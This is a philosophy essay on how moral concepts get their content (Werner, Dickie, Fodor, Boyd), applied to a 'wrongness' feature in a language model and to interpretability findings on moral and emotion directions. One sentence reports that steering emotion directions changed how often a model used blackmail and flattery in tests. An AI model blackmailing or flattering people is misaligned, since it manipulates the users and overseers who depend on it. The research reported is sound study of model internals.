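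Werner also thinks we should find out how good and bad are related by thinking about good and bad, not by arguing that ethics must be asymmetrical because our words would otherwise fail to refer. *Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology* (2023) defends the more general claim that an argument from a theory of how moral words refer cannot justify a conclusion about what is right.

A network can also fail because part of it is faulty. If our concept of desert refers to nothing, and we partly define justice, punishment and gratitude in terms of it, then it is unclear whether those concepts refer to anything. Or suppose we treat it as a platitude that nobody is ever obliged both to do something and not to do it, but such dilemmas exist. No property would then exactly meet the job description for "obliged". Werner accepts that a reasonable theory will tolerate some such error, but he doubts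 we can be confident that our moral concepts stay within that limit.

On Suikkanen's account, a thinker must have many convictions about what is good, right or unjust, and draw the inferences that connect them. A single state that responded to bad things but had no inferential links to anything else would have no place in a network, and so no role that could fix its content. But if the network is asymmetrical without Wedgwood's rule, the account doesn't require her to want or intend anything.

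### Justification in the place of causes

Werner's own proposal starts from a claim that nearly all non-naturalists accept, that people have some moral knowledge. If they do, some way of forming moral beliefs leads to the truth, and not by luck. Werner suggests that this method also settles what the beliefs are about.

He adapts the idea from Imogen Dickie's *Fixing Reference* (2015), which concerns thoughts about ordinary objects. Dickie begins with two principles. The first connects aboutness with truth by saying that a thought that attributes a property to an object is true if and only if the object has the property. The second connects truth with justification by saying that, in general, a person with a justified belief will be unlucky if it is false and not merely lucky if it is true. Suppose your beliefs are about the grey mug in your cupboard. They are true only if that mug is as you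 believe it to be. If they are justified, you will be unlucky if they don't match the mug and not merely lucky if they do.

Dickie also argues for the converse. If the way you justify a set of beliefs makes them match that mug, and not by luck, then the beliefs are about it. They could hardly be about an identical mug in someone else's kitchen, because you don't stand in the same relation to it, and it is hard to see how beliefs that reliably track a mug could be about nothing. So a set of beliefs is about an object if and only if its means of justification converges on that object.

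People justify beliefs about the same thing in several ways, so Dickie assigns each concept a proprietary means of justification, the one that takes precedence when sources conflict. If you can see a packet of tofu in the fridge while your roommate shouts from the next room that there is none left, you will believe what you see. Werner doubts that one kind of evidence always takes precedence, and instead looks for the source on which the other evidence ultimately rests. Most people believe mathematical theorems because mathematicians vouch for them, but that testimony ultimately rests on a proof. He thinks moral beliefs also have a fundamental source, though he grants that this is contentious.

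Werner applies Dickie's principle to properties as well as objects, and he holds that the means of justification determines what a concept is about, whereas Dickie thinks that neither is more basic. He imagines a non-naturalist who believes that people learn basic moral truths through a faculty of rational insight, whose workings he leaves open. When conditions are good, its verdicts converge on the facts about wrongness. People also form moral beliefs from what they see or hear from others, but on this view those sources give no fundamental moral information, so only rational insight fixes what the concept "wrong" is about. The concept therefore refers to wrongness even though wrongness has caused nothing. It does not refer to goodness, because the verdicts could then be true only by luck.

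Werner's theory handles Anya's case well, though he does not return to it. She justifies her O\* judgements by finding out what hurts rabbits, so O\* is about hurting rabbits, whatever she then intends to do. The way people justify a judgement supplies the input condition that Wedgwood's rule lacked.

### The charge of circularity

Dickie would reject Werner's use of her principle. She argues that we understand justification as whatever tends to produce true beliefs, and that we can't say which beliefs are true until we know what they are about. An account that uses justification to explain what beliefs are about therefore seems to assume what it should explain.

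Werner replies that this argument would also refute causal theories. A causal theorist has to discount the other animals that sometimes make people think of dogs, without saying that the thought is about dogs, and nobody supposes that this is impossible in principle. The epistemic theorist similarly has to separate the beliefs that fix content from those that are justified but false through bad luck. For vision, she could list the conditions in which it works well, such as good lighting and being awake and sober, without mentioning what the person is looking at. To exclude the remaining errors, she could require that the belief not come about in a deviant way. Werner presents this only as a sketch, and says that if it fails, every theory that ties content to something outside the thinker has the same problem.

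Good conditions are harder to specify for rational insight than for vision. We can list good conditions for seeing because we have many independent ways to check what people see. For moral insight, one might suggest being calm, impartial and well informed about the natural facts, but a utilitarian and a Kantian can meet all these conditions and still disagree about whether to kill one person to save five. To say whose insight is working well, we seem to need to know which of them is right about wrongness, and that presupposes that their beliefs are about wrongness. Werner recognizes this problem and insists that no account of epistemic luck may rely on the referent in this way, but he does not provide an account that meets this requirement.

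The natural double is a problem here too. If rational insight leads people to judge acts wrong exactly when they are wrong, it also leads them to judge acts wrong exactly when they have the disjunctive property. Luck could not make the judgements match one property and miss the other. Werner answers that distinct properties can't share all their features, so wrongness must have some that its double lacks. But this difference can affect what the beliefs are about only if the beliefs are sensitive to those features, and no belief about a particular act would reveal the difference. A non-naturalist might say that insight also justifies beliefs about wrongness itself, for instance that it is simple or that it is not a natural property. These would be true of wrongness and false of the double. Naturalists deny that anyone has such an insight.

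In a note, Werner considers the possibility that rational insight converges on a natural property at least as fundamental as wrongness, in which case moral concepts would refer to that property. He thinks this is unlikely because non-naturalists take value to be fundamental or nearly so. This reason amounts to an appeal to reference magnetism, which suggests that magnetism and the epistemic theory depend on each other. Magnetism requires another theory to make non-natural properties candidates for reference, and justification might do that. The epistemic theory requires a way to choose between wrongness and its double, and it seems to rely on eliteness.

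### What depends on moral knowledge

On Werner's account, a system has a concept of wrongness only if it has beliefs it can justify and there is a source of justification that leads to the truth about wrongness other than by luck. Not every use of the concept has to draw on that source. A person who calls an act wrong because her neighbour does, or because she has reasoned badly, can still be thinking about wrongness, just as someone who guesses at a theorem is thinking about mathematics. But a state that merely occurred on the right occasions, and could be neither justified nor unjustified, would not be about wrongness.

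Not every source of moral knowledge could fix evaluative content. Some non-naturalists hold that anyone who fully grasps moral concepts can thereby know certain moral truths. Werner argued in *Why conceptual competence won’t help the non-naturalist epistemologist* (2018) that this strategy undermines their ability to explain how moral beliefs have robustly evaluative content. The strategy can't help the epistemic theory either, because a person must already have the concept, with its content, before her grasp of it can justify anything. Moral perception, which Werner defends elsewhere, may face a similar difficulty. If seeing a cat burn justifies the belief that something bad is happening only because the experience already represents badness, then the justification can't be what gives the experience that content.

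Werner admits some irony in answering an objection to non-naturalism by appealing to its account of moral knowledge, which many philosophers consider its weakest part. But he sees an advantage in reducing two objections to one. A non-naturalist who explained how people can have moral knowledge would also have explained how they can have moral beliefs, and philosophers have worked much longer on the first problem. He concludes that non-naturalists are "not out of the woods" until someone provides the explanation.

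On most views, even if a sceptic showed that our moral beliefs were unjustified, they would still be about value and might be true by luck. But if the epistemic theory is correct and no means of justification converges on non-natural value, then moral concepts do not refer to non-natural value, and we could not even guess the truth about it by luck.

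## What each view says about a feature in a neural network

Philosophers developed these theories for human thoughts, whose histories nobody can trace in full. A feature in a language model is easier to study, because researchers can record every activation and, in principle, read every text that shaped it. Suppose they find a direction in a model's activation space that responds to descriptions of cruelty, theft and broken promises. The causal chain behind each activation runs back through training and the training texts to people's judgements and the events they judged. Philosophers with different theories of content will identify different points in this chain as what the feature is about.

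### From a broken promise to an activation

Ruth lends her brother her savings. He promises to repay her within a year, but spends the money on a car and stops answering her calls. The broken promise and the loss are natural facts. They make his action wrong, and they also make Ruth angry. She judges that he has wronged her and writes about it on a forum, where strangers reply that he ought to be ashamed. Engineers later train a language model on text that includes the thread.

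During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. After a great many adjustments, the model may well have a direction that separates accounts like Ruth's from recipes and weather reports, because this helps it predict words like "ashamed". Later a user types that her landlord has kept a deposit he had agreed to return. Her sentence produces a list of activations *h*, and the sum *h · d* passes the threshold, so the feature is active.

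Ruth's loss, her judgement, her post and the model's training help to explain why the model has the feature. The sentence about the landlord explains why the feature is active now. The landlord may not exist, since the user could be writing a novel or setting a law exam. If wrongness is causally inert, it is part of neither explanation.

### What the feature would be about

The verdicts below are about whether the feature represents wrongness. The natural double of wrongness is the enormous disjunctive property that all and only wrong acts have.

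| Position | What the feature is about | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No state can be about an inert property | Harm and loss, disapproval, or certain words; perhaps nothing | Only properties with effects can cause activations, and wrongness has none |
| States can carry information about value without being its effects | Wrongness and its natural double, equally | An activation makes both equally probable |
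| Value is a natural property with effects | Wrongness, if it shapes what people write and so shapes the feature | Wrongness is then among the causes in the chain |
| People perceive value through its grounds | Not wrongness, unless the feature takes its content from people who perceived it | The model receives descriptions of the grounds, not the grounds |
| Practical role fixes content | Wrongness, if the feature leads the model to form intentions | What a concept does in decisions settles what it is about |
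| Reference magnets fix content | Wrongness, if the feature has a place in a network of moral convictions | The word or concept refers to the most fundamental property that fits |
| Justification fixes content | Wrongness, if the feature belongs to beliefs that a truth-conducive method justifies | The method settles what the beliefs are about |

A causal theorist who thinks value is inert must still decide whether the feature represents harm, disapproval or words, and disapproval is a strong candidate. Fodor held that a symbol is about dogs if other things trigger it only because dogs do. If people had never condemned cruelty but had still condemned other things, such as blasphemy, the model would presumably still have developed a feature for condemned acts, and accounts of cruelty would not have activated it. If the training text had contained no trace of condemnation, it is hard to see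 what would have led the model to group cruelty with broken promises. So the feature seems to respond to wrong acts because people condemn them, and by Fodor's condition it is about condemned acts.

A theory that ties content to success, as Shea's does, will give a similar result. Training kept the feature because it improved the model's predictions. A writer who disapproves of what she describes is likely to go on to use words like "ashamed", so the feature's correlation with her disapproval explains the improvement. Its correlation with wrongness helps only to the extent that writers disapprove of what is wrong.

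Disapproval and wrongness don't always coincide, so researchers could try to test which of them the feature follows. Old newspapers ran advertisements for slave auctions without condemning them, and preachers denounced harmless heresies in old sermons. A feature that was inactive on the advertisements and active on the sermons would be following the writer's disapproval. But activity on the advertisements would not show that the feature follows wrongness, because more recent writers in the training text condemn slavery, and the feature could be following their disapproval. A better test would use wrongs that hardly anybody has condemned yet, but researchers would disagree about which acts those are.

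A naturalist can answer that wrongness regulates the feature by means of disapproval, as dogs regulate thoughts of dogs by means of light. She would then count the feature's activity on the sermons as error. But Boyd's theory requires that people's errors tend to diminish over time, and nothing corrects a model's weights once its makers stop training it. People's corrections reach the feature only if the makers train a new version on newer text. According to *Good on Twin Earth* (2014), "normatively significant kinds" do the regulating, and we discover them by improving our moral theory, not by deferring to scientists. If that is right, researchers who study the network would have to do some ethics before they could say what the feature is about.

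Defenders of moral perception have less to say about the feature. The weak causal condition requires wrongness, or the simpler properties through which we perceive it, to help cause the experience. When a user types "the cat screamed", no scream reaches the model, and the same words could describe a cat that never existed. A model that also accepts images might be better placed to meet this condition. Väyrynen's rival explanation fits text more easily, since he pointed out that a moral impression can come from a description or imagination as well as from a scene. Someone who reads about the cat also judges the burning wrong without perceiving it.

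The remaining accounts don't apply to a direction on its own, because a direction is at most an ingredient of a conviction or belief, as the concept of wrongness is an ingredient of the belief that stealing is wrong. A defender of reference magnetism would ask whether the model infers "he ought to give it back" from "he stole it". Werner thinks that justification fixes content, and a model's moral opinions seem to rest on what people have written. He holds that testimony counts as justification only because it goes back to some more fundamental source, such as rational insight. So unless the model has such a source of its own, its feature could be about wrongness only because some of the people who wrote the text had one.

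### Directions that researchers have found

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They used pairs of short phrases that differ in a word or two, with one version better than the other. Some pairs are moral, such as someone comforting or mocking a crying child at a playground. Others concern prudence, manners, taste or evidence, such as inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip. A third group doesn't involve anyone's conduct, such as a harvest after steady rain or after severe drought. Five annotators rated the pairs without knowing how the researchers had classified them, and 227 pairs remained.

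The researchers measured a model's verdict on a phrase by adding up the probabilities the model gave to 14 words such as "acceptable" and "right" as the next word, then subtracting those of 14 words such as "wrong" and "bad". The gap between the verdicts on the two versions shows how strongly the model prefers the better one. They then computed a direction by subtracting the average activations on the worse versions from the average on the better ones, using only non-moral pairs such as the one about the tent. Adding this direction to the activations on other pairs raised the verdicts on both versions by 40% to 240% of the usual gap. This happened in all 14 models, for moral conduct, non-moral conduct and harvests. A direction computed from moral pairs alone was similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.94, where 1 would mean the same direction.

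If the imagined feature is like this direction, "wrongdoing" is too narrow a label, since nobody does wrong when the rain fails. "Badness in general" fits better. But the researchers read the verdicts from evaluative words, so a direction that only made words of praise more probable would also have raised the verdicts.

Their second finding shows how easily a feature can be mislabelled. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that redescribe a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. In one small Llama model they found 91 features that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones. Their average activation was 0.150 on the moral prompts and 0.001 on the neutral ones. When the neutral prompts ended in "morally" instead of a word like "typically", the average rose to 0.096, and when the moral prompts ended in "typically", it fell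 to 0.007. The features mostly followed the word "morally", though someone who had seen only the first two averages might have concluded that they were about morality.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions, which gave one direction per emotion. The main way the directions differ corresponds to how pleasant the emotion is. Across the 45 emotions with human ratings, the correlation was 0.81.

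These directions respond to more than emotional wording. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking a painkiller, and the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. Activation along the "terrified" direction rose in the later layers at the dangerous dose, although the user sounded just as cheerful. The fear direction therefore responds to something like danger, which Prinz's theory identifies as the content of human fear. As with wrongness and disapproval, this leaves open whether the direction is about danger or about the alarm a person would express on reading the message.

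They also changed what the model preferred. The model chose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, which included helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings. The researchers used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. If the scale works as it does in chess, an activity that had won half its comparisons would win about 77% after the first change and 15% after the second.

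### What probes and interventions measure

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label, such as the kind of standard at stake, from a model's activations. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations carry information about what the label stands for. This success doesn't show whether the rest of the model uses that information.

Liga and colleagues identified, in each model, ten attention heads that strongly affect moral verdicts. Attention heads are components that bring information from earlier words to later ones. A probe could tell from the output of these heads whether a pair concerned morality, prudence, manners, taste or evidence in 83% of cases, where guessing would succeed in 20%. It did just as well on ten heads chosen at random. Liga and colleagues then tested the effect of removing heads on the models' verdicts about 400 one-sentence scenarios from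 a standard collection, half of them acceptable and half not. Removing the ten identified heads reduced the difference between the verdicts on the two halves by 37% to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%. So information about the kind of standard is easy to find in many places, but the verdicts depend on some heads far more than others.

This also explains how their results can fit with those of *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which found separate directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The directions distinguished Reddit posts by the moral concerns that people had labelled in them, although the models never saw those labels. Models can distinguish kinds of moral concern and still use largely the same parts to reach a verdict about all of them.

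Even for a single concept, the direction that best detects it may not be the best one for steering the model's output. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares these directions for truthfulness and sentiment. The two directions differed in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, layer and concept tested.

High probe accuracy can also mislead researchers about what information a network contains. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to recognise 15 emotions in dialogues where a character might express an emotion or hide it. It identified 71% of naturally expressed emotions and 76% of hidden ones, while guessing would get 7% right. But when they ran it over ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. They suspect that the probe had learned quirks of its training dialogues.

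An informational theorist can therefore use probe results as evidence about a feature's content. They can show that the feature carries more information about badness than about pain, as in the calculation with a hundred situations. Interventions are evidence about what the feature does, which matters if practical role or success fixes content. Of the intervention results, the change in preferences between activities comes closest to Wedgwood's rule, which leads from a judgement to an intention. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that their directions affected how often the model used blackmail and flattery in tests. But a feeling of hostility is not a judgement that something is wrong, and in the preference test the model only printed the letter of an activity it was not going to carry out.

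Liga and colleagues also ran a test without evaluative words, in which the models chose between two options. Removing the ten special heads again reduced the models' preference for the better option, by a median of 24% for moral pairs. But this reduction was larger than the reduction from every random set of heads in only 6 of the 14 models. The evidence linking these heads to choice is therefore weaker than the evidence linking them to words like "wrong".

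### The same experiment twice

Researchers can test whether a feature responds to the word "morally" by changing the word and keeping the act the same. To test in this way whether a feature responds to wrongness or to the natural property that always accompanies it, they would need two situations with the same natural facts, only one of which was wrong. No such pair exists, because wrongness supervenes on the natural facts.

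The problem also affects the arithmetic. A standard way to find a direction, like those described above, is to take a difference of averages:

*d* = average of *h* over wrong acts − average of *h* over other acts.

The wrong acts are the same acts as those that have the natural double, so averaging over either group gives the same direction. Probes cannot separate the two properties either, since every state carries the same information about both. Steering replaces *h* with *h* + *αd*, where *α* sets the strength of the change. This adds the same numbers to the same activations whichever property the researcher has in mind, so every later effect on the model's words or choices will also be the same.

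Writing about impossible situations does not get around this. A researcher can give the model a story in which cruelty harms its victims exactly as it does in life but "is not wrong", and see whether the feature stops activating. If it does, she has learned that a text's claims about wrongness affect the feature as well as its claims about harm. But the test only distinguishes two ways of representing something, and both can represent the same property, as "water" and "H2O" do.

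Taking the network apart would not help either. Opening up Sober's machine shows that it responds to the angles of the plates and not to their sides. A complete account of the network might show that the feature depends on words for injury or signs of anger, but it could not show that the feature depends on inert wrongness, because an inert property cannot affect any part of a network. It would probably not show that the feature depends on the disjunctive double either, since no detector checks an endless list. A naturalist will see this as a reason to identify the content with something on a short list of natural properties. A non-naturalist can reply that a complete account of the brain would leave out wrongness too, and that she never expected to learn from neurons what a moral thought is about.

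### Inheriting reference from the people who wrote the text

If Fodor's condition makes the feature about condemned acts, it also makes a text-only model's dog feature about whatever writers call dogs, since the model has never met a dog. This seems wrong to philosophers who think that people can refer to things they have never met because others have met them. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give the example of Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that he proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel proved this, so when Luke repeats the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same words in the sand would have said nothing. Luke's word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

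A language model's words might refer for the same reason, since its input consists of words that people used to refer to things. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved this. They think it depends on whether a model belongs to our linguistic community, and they leave open whether it would need an implicit intention to use words as the community does. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) propose a less demanding condition, under which a new inscription can have meaning because an appropriate causal chain connects it to an original one. On their view, even a program that chose single words by frequency would produce meaningful words, though its strings of words would not seem meaningful as wholes.

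It is harder to see how a feature could inherit reference. When a model prints "wrong", it prints the same word that Ruth used in her post, and that word has a history. Nobody wrote the direction *d*. Training formed it from many texts, and another model trained on the same texts may have different numbers in its place. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports that a simple mathematical map between two models' activations lets a probe for truthfulness or sentiment keep 81% to 91% of its above-chance performance in the second model, so the two models have corresponding directions. This does not show that either direction was inherited from the other, since two people can independently arrive at the same way of sorting leaves.

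Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, suggest a connection that does not require copying. They argue that philosophers have fitted their theories of reference too closely to human beings, and that training on labelled examples can set what an AI system's category refers to, as naming does for our words. The category might then refer either to the property the examples share or to the property the labellers had in mind. Cappelen and Dever leave the content of a system's internal states for later work, so applying the proposal to features goes beyond what they propose. It is not obvious that the proposal applies to a feature that formed without labels, as the imagined one did. Researchers who later call the feature "wrongdoing" cannot have given it its content in this way, because the feature already existed.

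Even where people supplied labels, neither of Cappelen and Dever's two candidates removes the difficulty about value. Acts that share wrongness also share its natural double, so what the acts have in common cannot settle whether the feature is about wrongness or its double. If the labellers' intentions settle this instead, the feature is about wrongness only if the labellers could already think about wrongness.

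A feature might also inherit its content from a whole tradition of thought. On the Schroeters' later view, as Werner describes it, individual thoughts, as well as words, take their content from the tradition they belong to. A feature could perhaps belong to our moral tradition if the model relied on it whenever it used or interpreted our moral words. Researchers could test this by removing the feature and seeing whether the model could still tell an apology from an excuse or explain what it means to forgive. The 91 features that followed the word "morally" show that association with a moral word would not be enough.

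Werner thinks that the Schroeters may be able to show that many thoughts concern the same property, but that this leaves open *which* property they concern. Every version of inheritance leaves a similar question open, because inheritance only passes on reference that already exists. The history of the name "Peano" goes back to a man who signed papers, and the history of "water" to the stuff in lakes. The history of "wrong" goes back through Ruth and her parents to people who condemned killings and thefts. Those acts affected the people who condemned them. If wrongness itself had no effects, Enoch's question of how a word comes to refer to an inert property arises about the first of these people, and the word's later history doesn't answer it.

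A non-naturalist who accepts that a model's words inherit their meaning from ours can claim that the model's word "wrong" is about wrongness if ours is, and perhaps that the feature is too. A naturalist can make the same claim, but takes wrongness to be a natural property. An expressivist will say that the model has inherited a word for expressing disapproval, whether or not the model disapproves of anything.

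Naturalists who follow Boyd face a further complication. A model learns from texts of many centuries and cultures, and Mandelkern and Linzen mention the suggestion that it belongs to many linguistic communities at once, which could make its reference indeterminate. They add that people are plausibly in the same position on a smaller scale. If different properties regulated "wrong" in different communities, the model would be like Simon, the traveller who moved to a planet where people used "ought" differently, except that it would have learned the word on all the planets at once. Putnam settles such questions for "elm" and "beech" by deference to people who can tell the trees apart. That would help here only if the communities agreed about who the experts on wrongness are.
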